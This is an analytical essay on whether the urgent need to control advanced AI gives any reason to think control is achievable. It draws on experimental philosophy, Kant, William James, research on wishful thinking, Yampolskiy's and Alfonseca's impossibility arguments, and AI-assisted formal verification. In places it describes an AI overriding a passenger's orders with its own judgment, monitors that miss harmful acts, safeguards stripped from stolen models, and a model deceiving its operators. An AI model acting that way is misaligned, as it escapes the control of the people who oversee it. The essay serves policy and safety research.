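The critics' arguments have not settled the question. In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, Turri asked 118 people to draw bars on a timeline to show how long Alex was able to keep a promise, how long it was worth encouraging him, and how long he was responsible for keeping it. Alex has promised to deliver a document by 4 pm, and in one version he has to start driving by 3 pm to make it. On average, participants who read that version marked his ability as ending at about 3:16 and the point of encouraging him at about 3:17, but his responsibility at about 4:09. This seems to show a duty lasting longer than an ability, with no ambiguity about the times being compared. However, some participants may have drawn the responsibility bar up to the deadline in the promise. Turri thinks that "ought" both describes responsibilities and encourages people to fulfil them, and that only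 the encouragement presupposes ability. This is close to Bradley's distinction between stating an ideal and guiding a decision, and it would explain why small changes in wording have such large effects.

#### What these judgments show about the principle

Lay judgments are good evidence about what "ought" ordinarily means. The experiments show at least that people readily say things that contradict the principle, so a philosopher can't assert that everyone finds it obvious. The principle could still be true, though. As Cohen points out, defenders such as Vranas and Michael Zimmerman never claimed it was obvious, and people can fail to notice what their own concepts imply. A philosopher could also adopt a stricter concept of duty than the ordinary one, although Henne and colleagues reply that the philosopher would then have to explain why the stricter concept is better. And whether anyone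 has a duty to do the impossible is a moral question, which a majority of online participants could get wrong.

The experiments could not show whether a duty is evidence of an ability, because the experimenters told participants what each person could and couldn't do. But a few participants did not believe them. In the last study by Kurthy and colleagues, the man who sees the girl drowning suffers a "sudden full body paralysis". Eleven of the 41 participants said he was still obligated to save her, and about half of those explained that he wasn't truly unable. "You have to overcome your fear a person's life is at stake", one wrote. Across the four stories, the share of participants who said the duty remained rose with the seriousness of the outcome, from under 1 percent for the missed airport pickup to 27 percent for the drowning girl. Kurthy and colleagues tentatively suggest that higher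 stakes made people more hopeful that something could still be done.

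## Whether needing or pursuing a thing is a reason to think it possible

People who become more hopeful as the stakes rise may be making a mistake. But Kant thought such hope is reasonable for one special end. He argued that anyone with a duty to pursue that end may assume it is attainable, even without evidence. If a similar argument worked for AI, people who need to control it, or who are working to do so, could reasonably assume that control is possible before anyone had found a way to achieve it.

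### Kant's argument from the highest good

The special end was the highest good, a world in which people are happy in proportion to how virtuous they are. The argument that Kant gives in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) runs roughly as follows:

1. People ought to pursue the highest good.
2. To pursue an end, a person must take it to be attainable.
3. So people are entitled to assume that the highest good is attainable.
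4. It is attainable only if certain conditions hold: people are free, their souls are immortal, and there is a God who matches happiness to virtue.
5. So people are entitled to assume that these conditions hold.

Kant called the assumptions in line 5 postulates. He thought the argument supports a practical faith in God, freedom and immortality rather than knowledge of them. People may rely on these assumptions when they act, although they can't prove them. He added that nobody could command such a faith, and that it may waver at times even in well-meaning people. He was also glad that proof is out of reach, because he thought that if people were certain God would reward and punish them, most would do their duty out of fear, like puppets.

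The argument depends on the three postulates being beyond theoretical proof or refutation, which Kant believed he had already shown. Kahn's *Kant, the Practical Postulates, and Clifford's Principle* states the premise this supports: if there are practical grounds for believing something, and no theoretical grounds against it, then people ought to believe it. Claims about controlling AI are not beyond refutation, because evidence can count against them. Engineers can attack a monitor to see whether it fails, and mathematicians can look for proofs that a certain method will never work. Accepting all of Kant's ethics therefore does not entitle someone to assume that a safeguard is possible while there are tests to run.

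The last two steps are also open to challenge. In *Faith in Kant*, Longworth (2014) notes that nature might be organised so that virtue leads to happiness without God arranging it. If several arrangements would make an end attainable, assuming that it is attainable gives no reason to pick one of them. So even if a company were entitled to assume that somebody can control advanced AI, that alone would give it no reason to think that its own method will succeed.

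Longworth also asks why a duty to pursue an end should entitle people to assume that the conditions for achieving it hold, when the duty might only require them to look for evidence. In Kant's case the search would be hopeless, so requiring it would leave people unable to proceed. A developer with a duty to keep its system under control can look for evidence, and that duty is a strong reason to find out whether its safeguards work.

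### Wizenmann's lover

The German philosopher Thomas Wizenmann objected to this style of argument in a 1787 open letter to Kant. According to Walschots (2024), in *Thomas Wizenmann*, the letter's most important claim is the example of a lover who infers that his beloved loves him back simply because he needs this to be so. Marcus Willaschek's *The primacy of practical reason and the idea of a practical postulate* (2010) retells the story with Peter, who is secretly in love with his colleague Mary. He firmly believes that she loves him too, although she has never shown him more than friendliness. Most people would call his belief irrational. Wizenmann's explanation was that a reason with no bearing on a thing's credibility can't make it more credible.

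Kant replied in a footnote. In his version of the example, the lover has imagined an ideal beauty and concludes that she must exist somewhere. He agreed with Wizenmann about needs that come from inclination, meaning what a person happens to want. Such a need doesn't show that its object exists, even for the person who feels it, and it isn't binding on anyone else. He thought the need behind the postulates was different because it comes from the moral law, which binds every rational being. In the main text he applied the same distinction to means, writing that people are "in nowise justified in assuming" that the means to something are possible merely because they wish for it.

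That remark counts against taking the fact that human survival depends on controlling AI as evidence that AI can be controlled. The desire to survive is very strong and almost universal, but it is still an inclination.

Someone might recast the need to control AI as a duty, since people plausibly owe it to one another to keep humanity alive. That brings the case closer to Kant's, but a developer can fulfil a duty to protect people from its system by not building it. Unless control is the only way left to fulfil the duty, the duty gives no reason to assume that control is possible. Even if it is the only way left, evidence could show that assumption to be false.

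Kant's reply also doesn't refute Wizenmann's main point, because a need that binds every rational being is no better as evidence than one lover's need. Kant could accept this because he was offering a faith to act on. But a regulator who asks whether a company can stop its system wants to know whether it is true that it can, and the company's faith doesn't help answer that.

### Whether an end has to seem attainable

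The second line of Kant's argument is an instance of the attainability principle, that a person can make something their end only if they take it to be attainable. The principle doesn't mention God or morality, so it could apply to someone whose end is to control AI. It has some initial appeal, since a person who said "I am going to end war, which nobody can do" would seem to have misunderstood what they were doing.

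The principle can also lead away from Kant's conclusion. Longworth divides the conditions of success into those that depend on the agent's own actions and those that the agent can't affect. Suppose that rationally pursuing an end requires holding that all these conditions are met, and that rationally holding this requires evidence. Then nobody can rationally pursue an end without evidence that the conditions they can't affect are met. Kant would have to deny that evidence is always required, and Longworth tries to work out how he could.

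A laboratory that aims to control AI can decide some of the conditions for control itself, such as whether its staff do the research and whether operators follow the procedures, but it can't decide whether its competitors will cooperate or whether people will ever learn to interpret the inner workings of an advanced system. If the attainability principle holds and belief requires evidence, a laboratory that knows nothing about these circumstances should doubt whether control is a sensible goal for it. It has no grounds to conclude that the circumstances are favourable.

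#### Weaker attitudes that might be enough

Critics of the principle argue that people can sensibly pursue an end without believing it is attainable. Perhaps they only need to act as if it were. A rescue team may search for a missing hiker as if she were alive, because the search is worthwhile if she is. But the decision to search doesn't settle what the team should believe, and a leader who told the hiker's family that she was alive would be going beyond the evidence. Safety researchers can likewise work as if control were possible without telling anyone that it is.

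The Kant scholar Paul Guyer thinks it is rational to pursue the highest good as long as the idea of it is not self-contradictory. Logical possibility may be enough for an ideal, such as a world without famines, but someone who sets out to achieve something relies on people being able to bring it about. No one should plan on a single person understanding and correcting every AI system on Earth, even though the idea is not self-contradictory.

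Another objection is that people can aim to approximate an end they cannot reach. An author can try to publish a book with as few errors as possible, knowing that some will remain. Defenders of Kant have answered that getting closer to an unattainable end is not always an improvement. If a patient needs three doses of anaesthetic for an operation and the hospital has only two, giving two may be worse than giving none, because the patient might wake up during the surgery.

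Partial control of AI can be like the two doses. If a monitor catches half of a system's harmful acts, and the operator connects the system to a power grid only because of the monitor, everyone may be worse off than without it. But if the operator would have connected the system anyway, and each harmful act does separate and repairable damage, catching half of the acts prevents about half of the damage. The anaesthetic example shows only that people have to check whether partial control would help or harm. Where it would help, they can pursue it without assuming that full control is possible.

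Willaschek raises the most damaging objection. In his example, a badly prepared student takes a test. He doesn't believe that he will pass and isn't even sure that he can, but he doesn't believe that passing is impossible either, so he does his best. This doesn't seem irrational. If so, a person can rationally pursue an end without believing it attainable, as long as he doesn't believe it unattainable. Pursuing an end would then give no support to the belief that it can be attained.

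Longworth's discussion of lotteries suggests why the student seems reasonable. Someone can buy a ticket in a fair lottery with the aim of winning, but they can't *decide* to win, only to try. Deciding to do something may well involve believing that one will do it, so deciding to try may involve believing that one will try, but it doesn't involve believing that one will succeed.

#### Ends that people pursue together

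A defender of the attainability principle can reply that the student is not yet fully committed to passing. On this view, the principle describes what it is to make something one's end, rather than setting a rule for consistent beliefs. People who adopt an end also adopt the means to it. Someone who has resolved to learn Polish has a reason to study tonight because she sees studying as contributing to her Polish. If she stopped thinking she could learn it, studying would no longer make sense to her as a step towards that end. The student may be rational to try, but he hasn't taken a stand on whether his efforts can lead to a pass, so passing doesn't yet guide him as a real end would.

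For ends that people share, the defence requires a more modest belief. Each person has to think that the group can achieve the end, partly through that person's own actions. A violinist can't perform a symphony alone, but she can make the performance her end because she thinks that the orchestra can perform it and that her playing will contribute. This also answers one argument for aiming at approximations, since a group needn't settle for less just because no individual can achieve the end alone.

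Control of AI is a shared end of this sort. It depends on the researchers who design safeguards, the companies that install them, the operators who respond to alarms, and perhaps the governments that enforce the use of safeguards. Under the principle, an engineer who improves one monitor can have control of AI as her end only if she thinks people can achieve it together, though she doesn't have to think she can make AI safe by herself.

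Even so, an observer can infer from the principle only what the engineer assumes. Alchemists aimed to turn lead into gold by chemical means. If the principle is true, they assumed this was attainable, and they were wrong. A violinist has better grounds for assuming that her orchestra can perform a symphony, because orchestras have done so before and her colleagues have turned up to rehearse. These facts would be evidence that the performance is possible even if she didn't care about it.

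The defence also lets people treat evidence that a goal is impossible as a reason not to adopt it. Engineers, for example, have a reason not to adopt the goal of building a faster-than-light spaceship, since nothing can travel faster than light. People are still deciding whether to build highly advanced AI and rely on controlling it, so they can't argue for this plan using assumptions that would come with adopting it.

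The engineer loses little if she remains in the student's position. She may give control a one in ten chance and work on it because the stakes are high. A philosopher might say that she is only trying and has not made control her end in the full sense, but that does not make her monitor any worse. She can also adopt a different end, finding out whether control is possible. She can achieve this whether or not it is, and it gives her a reason to publish her failures.

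### When belief helps to bring success about

There are cases in which believing that something will happen makes it more likely. The American philosopher William James used them in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", which attacked a rule proposed by the mathematician W. K. Clifford. Under Clifford's rule, it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that people may let their hopes decide between two beliefs when the choice is a live and important one that they can't avoid, and when evidence can't settle it. (Kant might seem to be on James's side, but Kahn argues that he would have sided with Clifford, partly because of what he wrote about lying and self-deception.)

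James gives friendship as one case. A person who assumes that a new acquaintance likes them will behave warmly, which helps to make it true, whereas someone who stays aloof until there is proof will probably never get any. In another case, a few bandits rob a whole train of passengers, who together could easily overpower them. Nobody resists, because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else joins in. If each believed that the others would rise too, they would all rise. In another essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality", James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber is less likely to slip if he believes he can make it, because confidence will steady his legs.

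Let p(c) be a person's chance of success when his confidence in success is c. His confidence is accurate when c = p(c). Suppose the climber has a 90 percent chance if he is 90 percent sure of himself, and a 30 percent chance if he is 30 percent sure. Either level of confidence would be accurate once he had it. He can't tell from the evidence he has beforehand which to adopt, but he is clearly better off with the higher one. If the gap is twenty metres wide, however, p(c) is zero for every c, and he will fall whatever he believes.

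Confidence can also be useful without being accurate. Suppose a research team has a 10 percent chance of success if its members are gloomy, and a 20 percent chance if they feel certain they will succeed. Certainty doubles the chance, but teams that feel certain will still be wrong four times out of five, and so will an investor or regulator who relies on their certainty.

James's cases apply best to the parts of AI control that depend on trust between people. Like the passengers on the train, several companies might each be willing to delay a dangerous product if they expected the others to do the same. A public promise that strengthened this expectation could help make it come true. But whether a monitor can detect a certain kind of deception depends on the monitor and the AI system being monitored. Confidence can affect this only indirectly, for example by attracting researchers and money.

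Belief may also reduce the effort that success depends on. A company that is sure somebody will solve the control problem in time may spend less on solving it, or release its products sooner. In that case p(c) falls as c rises, so confidence in success makes success less likely. James's argument therefore requires evidence about how confidence changes what people do. If hope is enough to keep them working, they don't need confidence as well.

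### How norms affect judgments of possibility

Needing a thing may be a poor reason to think it possible, but it could still cause people to think so. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) found that moral norms can influence what people consider possible. They gave online participants short stories about people with a problem and asked whether various ways of dealing with it were possible. In one story, which Phillips (2017) describes in a blog post, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. He might do something ordinary (hail a taxi), improbable (fix the car by banging on it), physically impossible (teleport), immoral (sneak onto public transport) or irrational (sell his car in exchange for a ride). They used 144 such events.

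Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to reflect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), those who could reflect called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while those in a hurry called as many as half impossible. Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives the hurried figure as almost 40 percent for immoral and irrational actions. The effect was smaller for irrational actions, which may explain the lower figure. Time pressure hardly changed judgments of ordinary actions. Phillips suggests that people solve problems quickly by considering only actions that are both feasible and worth doing, and treating the rest as if they were not options.

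The finding seems reliable. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated it in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. They also found that the effect depends on how immoral the act is, for example killing a person versus torturing a child. They expected a wartime setting to change what people saw as possible, since soldiers may permissibly kill enemy combatants, but the setting did not have the effect they predicted.

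A later study, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, tested the reverse influence, that of possibility on moral judgment. In one of its 12 stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Participants judged whether 240 actions across the stories were morally permissible. Those who answered quickly were more likely to reject actions that were merely improbable, irrational or impossible. They also distinguished less between the study's five questions, such as whether an action was acceptable and whether the person should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they answered slowly.

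These experiments don't directly test the belief that whatever people need must be possible. They show that people in a hurry tend to rule out bad actions, whereas someone who infers that control is possible because people need it accepts a good outcome that may not be possible. A person could make one mistake and not the other. The stories include impossible actions that would solve an urgent problem, such as zapping the nuts out of Emily's cake, but the experimenters did not compare stories with high and low stakes to see whether a greater need made the impossible solutions seem more possible. Buckwalter and Turri also found that people readily assign duties to those they know can't fulfil them, so people don't simply infer an ability from a duty.

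There may be an indirect connection. Releasing a powerful system that nobody can stop would be deeply irresponsible, so a person who has not thought about it for long may think that no company could do it, and conclude that the companies have their systems under control. The people at Suleyman's seminar who insisted that there "surely" had to be controls may have reasoned like this, but no experiment in this series has tested it. The effect also shrinks when people have time to think, as governments do when they decide on AI policy.

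### Whether people expect what they want

Psychologists have studied the influence of wishes more directly by asking people to predict events. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define the desirability bias as a tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. They point out that much of the apparent evidence for this bias is weak. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishes could explain this, but people may also have come to prefer a candidate because he looked like a winner, or learned things about him that made him seem both better and more likely to win. Excessive optimism doesn't prove the bias either, because people can underestimate a risk out of ignorance.

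To isolate the effect of the wish, experimenters have to change how much people want an outcome while keeping everything else the same. Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 studies that did so. The results depended on what people were predicting and on how the experimenters asked:

| Event | Yes-or-no prediction | Judgment of how likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance event, such as drawing a card | Strong, consistent bias in 14 studies | No sign of bias |
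| Real-world event, such as a contest | No studies | Some bias overall, but very mixed results in seven studies |

In most of the 14 studies, the experimenter tells participants how many cards in a deck are marked and whether a marked card will win or lose them money, then asks them to predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) reports that this bias is largest when exactly half the cards are marked, and that paying people for accuracy doesn't generally reduce it. But when experimenters ask how likely a marked card is, participants' answers don't depend on which card they want.

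This pattern suggests that people with no other basis for a guess choose the answer they prefer. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support this explanation. In some of them, participants chose between two answers to a trivia question and stood to win money if a particular answer was correct. The money had almost no effect on their choices, except when the questions were so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible.

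Later studies of real events found a more persistent bias. In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor asked American football fans for predictions every week of the 2008 season and rewarded accuracy. The fans were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks, and how much they wanted an outcome predicted their optimism even after the researchers controlled for many other factors. In *The heart trumps the head* (2017), Tappin, van der Leer and McKay asked 900 Americans which candidate they wanted to win the 2016 presidential election and which they expected to win, then gave them evidence about who was ahead. People changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched their earlier expectations.

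Predictions about AI control may be especially vulnerable to this bias, because the evidence is incomplete and experts disagree about what it shows. Someone who has to answer yes or no to "Will people be able to control it?" is in a similar position to a participant with an evenly divided deck. Asking for a probability would be better, although the elections and football matches suggest that this wouldn't remove the bias. Krizan and Windschitl also think people restrain their optimism when they know events will soon prove them right or wrong, but a claim that a future system will be controllable may go untested for years.

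Two things limit how far this research applies to AI developers. First, it mostly concerns outcomes that the forecaster can't influence, whereas developers have some influence over whether they achieve control. A runner who badly wants to win a race may train harder as a result, and would then be right to expect to do better. Second, strong wishes can also make people more pessimistic, because they want to avoid disappointment or feel that optimism would tempt fate. A researcher who desperately wants AI to be controllable might therefore underestimate the chance that it is.

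Wishes can also influence judgments about whether a safeguard is needed. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans a scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise this century, followed by a proposed remedy. Only 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. Liberals showed a similar tendency in another experiment, in which supporters of gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

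The prediction for AI is that people who would hate to see development stopped, and who think a halt is the only alternative to control, will tend to doubt either that advanced systems need controlling or that control is impossible. Those who would welcome a halt may like the conclusion that control is impossible, and so accept a weak argument for it.

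## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Some computer scientists have tried to show that advanced AI cannot be controlled. Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest case in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concluding that people can never fully control it and can hope only to make it safer, not completely safe. Others have proved narrower impossibility results, which show that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task in every case. The significance of each result therefore depends on which methods and which task it covers.

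### The case against every kind of control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as the question of how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to theirs. He thinks some AI is fully controllable. For example, people can control a program that plays noughts and crosses because anyone can check its source code. He concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that keeps improving itself. He reasons that if people could control that, they could control anything simpler. Failure in the hardest case would leave open whether simpler AI can be controlled, a question he sets aside for future work.

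He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: the car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym, because it has concluded that a workout would do them good.

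Further down the list, the car relies less on the passenger's orders and more on its own judgment. Yampolskiy thinks this creates a dilemma. People give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so a superintelligence that obeyed them would be dangerous. If it decided for itself what was good for them, it might treat them well, but they would no longer be in charge. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety". The two intermediate kinds of control have some of both problems, since people can still give bad orders and the machine still decides what the orders mean. He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually does without.

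The dilemma is a good argument that control isn't enough for safety, but a weaker argument that control is impossible. If people can reliably prevent or reverse what a system does, they control it, even if they use it to rob a bank. Half of the dilemma presupposes that control is possible, because people can misuse a superintelligence through bad orders only if it follows them. Ordinary machines also combine the four kinds of control without much trouble. For example, a lift goes to the floor the passenger chooses but won't open its doors between floors.

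Yampolskiy could reply that a lift, unlike advanced AI, can't end civilisation. He holds that there is no partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake, so anything short of a complete guarantee counts as failure. By that standard, advanced AI very likely can't be controlled, since engineers can't give a complete guarantee for a bridge either. But a system with a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe and a system with a one in a billion chance would both fail that standard, and the difference would matter to most people deciding whether to build one.

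His objections to specific methods are more practical. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it or adding an off switch, while motivational control shapes its goals. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary against a superintelligence, and he thinks designers would probably have to build in the right motivation from the start. Temporary control could still be enough for a short-term task, such as testing a system before its release.

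Self-improvement makes lasting control harder because every rewrite is another chance for something to go wrong. If each rewrite has an independent probability p of corrupting the system's goals, the probability that at least one of n rewrites does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of causing failure, a thousand rewrites give a 63 percent chance of failure. But if the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves with each rewrite because the system gets better at checking its own changes, the total stays below 0.2 percent however many rewrites there are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, therefore thinks that a proof of impossibility would have to show that no AI can modify itself while keeping this cumulative risk low in a way that its makers could know about, which the formula for cumulative risk doesn't show by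 itself.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that AI safety researchers assume the control problem has a solution, which nobody has rigorously established. He found no academic publication devoted to whether it does. The optimists he cites mostly offer opinions, sometimes with a probability. Tobias Baumann, for example, puts the chance of successfully aligning AI with its operators' goals at 90 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for the views of people who disagree. Yampolskiy finds the same lack of rigour among those who say control is impossible.

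Roman Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it. They do this only sometimes. Nobody has proved whether an ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly, yet researchers have spent decades looking for faster methods. Often the only way to show that a problem has a solution is to find one. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher in Yampolskiy's survey, thinks that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it might help everyone agree not to build the dangerous system.

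Advanced AI can be controlled if at least one method would work, so the claim that control is impossible means that every method would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. One working method would refute that claim, as Yudkowsky stresses. He also distinguishes between calling something impossible because it has been proved so from stated axioms and calling it impossible because the speaker cannot see a way to do it. Not having found a method so far is compatible with control being either possible or impossible.

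Yampolskiy wants to show that controlling advanced AI is impossible in the first of Yudkowsky's senses, but his paper is inconsistent about how much he has shown. He says that the problem is not solvable, but also that its status is not known "with any degree of confidence". In the abstract he claims only that arguments and evidence point towards uncontrollability.

The burden of proof depends on what someone wants to do. Researchers can start studying control while the question is open, because they need only a reasonable chance of learning something. A company that wants to build a self-improving superintelligence and rely on controlling it needs evidence that it can, and the lack of a proof that control is impossible doesn't count as evidence. Yampolskiy's complaint is strongest in this case. Someone who campaigns for a permanent ban because they think control is impossible also has a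 heavy burden, but a ban that lasts until somebody demonstrates control requires only that nobody has done so.

Yampolskiy also quotes a supposed theorem that "the global control problem has no solution". In the proof, an AI's makers have shown it to be safe, but somebody extracts the program, removes the safeguards and spreads copies that no one can recall, or else builds an unsafe system independently. This restates Suleyman's worry about stolen models as a proof, and it shows that making one system safe doesn't make them all safe. However, its premises about what people will be able to get hold of and distribute aren't laws of mathematics, and a government can try to make them false by restricting advanced chips.

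### The halting problem and the perfect harm-checker

A better-known argument does use a law of mathematics. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether that program would halt on that input. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a program that counts to ten and stops, or one that keeps adding one forever. Others are harder. Suppose a program checks the even numbers above two in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it halts depends on whether such a number exists, a question that dates from 1742. Running the program may not settle the matter, because if it is still going after a year, it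 might halt the next day or never.

Turing's result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program called Halt could determine whether any program halts on any given input. Then somebody could write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the program would halt, and stops if it wouldn't. So when Contrary is given its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt. That is impossible, so Halt can't exist.

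Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would bring Halt back:

1. Suppose that there is a program Harm(R, D) that always answers correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an action that certainly harms people.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets that far and hurts nobody.
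4. So Harm would classify HaltHarm as harmful exactly when T halts on I.
5. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, for every T and every I.
6. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

The argument only requires giving HaltHarm's text to the checker, not running it. The reasoning is sound, and it isn't specific to harm. A reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge points out that the core of the argument goes back to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice, which covers almost any question about what programs do.

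#### What the theorem covers

The theorem is that no single procedure can correctly decide whether a program is harmful for *every* program and input. It doesn't follow that there is some program that every procedure gets wrong. For any one program and input, either a checker that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer. These checkers are useless to someone who doesn't know which is right. That person needs a proof about the particular program, which the theorem doesn't rule out. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

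Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver contest. A busy beaver is the machine that, among all very simple machines with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No procedure can identify the winner for every number of states. When they wrote, nobody had settled the contest for five states, and about 40 machines remained in doubt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof. The winner, a machine found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps. So people can answer particular cases of a question that no procedure answers in general, but they can't count on being able to. The best six-state machine known in 2021 ran for more than 10 to the power of 36,534 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably expect a superintelligence to be harder to analyse than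 a machine with six states.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their argument about arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. CSER replies that engineers could restrict which programs it runs. In principle, a person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, but people choose what to work out for reasons, and nobody concludes that their behaviour is mathematically unpredictable. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection but think a restricted machine would be no help with society's hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right that people will want a general-purpose machine, but they don't show that curing a disease requires the ability to run every possible program without a time limit.

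Ordinary computers raise the same issue. Smartphones can run almost any program, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use them every day with no formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war. A superintelligence is more worrying because of how much harm it could do and how well it could adapt, but neither is part of the proof.

The proof also relies on unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory and a fixed input can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so in principle someone could find out whether it stops by waiting. This is hopeless in practice, because 300 bits have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. For real machines, the obstacle is the amount of computing needed, which clever analysis can sometimes reduce.

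The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the theorem, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, leaves out most of this. The text is more accurate, and explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### Ways to control a system without a perfect checker

The harm-checker in the proof has to handle every program, never make a mistake and never decline to answer. Engineers can drop any of these requirements.

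Developers can restrict what they build. In a programming language where every loop has a fixed limit, every program halts, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Such a language rules out some programs but still allows a great many useful ones.

Developers can accept a checker that refuses doubtful cases. Such a checker could run each program in isolation for a million steps and approve it only if it finishes by then without attempting any action on a forbidden list. If the isolated run matches the real one, this checker never approves a program that takes a forbidden action, but it rejects harmless programs that need two million steps. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking every harmful program while allowing every harmless one, and they prove that doing both is impossible. They also point out that sealing a superintelligence in a cage that lets no signals out would mean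 giving up its benefits.

Finally, engineers can settle for a limited guarantee that covers inputs up to a certain size or allows a small rate of error. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves concede that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The bank that wanted AI agents to handle payments needed its monitors to miss no more than 0.1 percent of harmful acts. Computability theory does not rule out such a monitor, though it also does not show that anyone can build one.

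#### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A recent project produced limited guarantees on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The project turned those tests into mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that no input below a certain size causes a crash.

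The limit was 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

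Whether a program will ever crash is another question that no procedure can answer for all programs, but Claude answered it for 239 test programs. Nobody has to trust Claude to believe the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker, a small program that other people have verified, rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense along the way. In this narrow setting, people can safely use the work of a system they don't understand and whose motives they can't inspect.

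*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the guarantees apply only to specified entry points into each library, and to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply to it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a proof covers only its model and its specification, which states exactly what the program should do. A library could meet the specification "never crashes" and still unpack every file incorrectly. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about such proofs but observes that formally verified systems still have bugs.

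#### Why a trained network is harder

A proof about code does not extend to a trained neural network that the code runs. The code for running a language model is fairly ordinary software that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. Engineers could prove that it does the arithmetic correctly and never crashes. The proof would still hold if the model were malicious, because whether a model is helpful or malicious depends mostly on the numbers, which come from training.

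A typical language model always halts if its answer has a length limit, because it takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word. The main difficulty is instead the specification. A proof checker can work with an exact requirement such as "never reads outside its own memory", but "never helps anyone commit fraud" has no exact meaning, and whether a particular sentence helps a fraudster depends on facts about the world that are not in the program. Tolmach and Klaus think specification has become the bottleneck even for ordinary code, now that AI has made proofs easier to produce.

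The other difficulty is that neural networks lack the structure that makes ordinary software easier to verify. Programmers write software in parts that each have a purpose, so a prover can establish what each part does and combine the results. Training sets a network's billions of numbers without any such plan. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that slightly brightening a picture of a handwritten 7 won't make the network read it as a 1, but this falls far short of proving that a large model won't deceive its operators.

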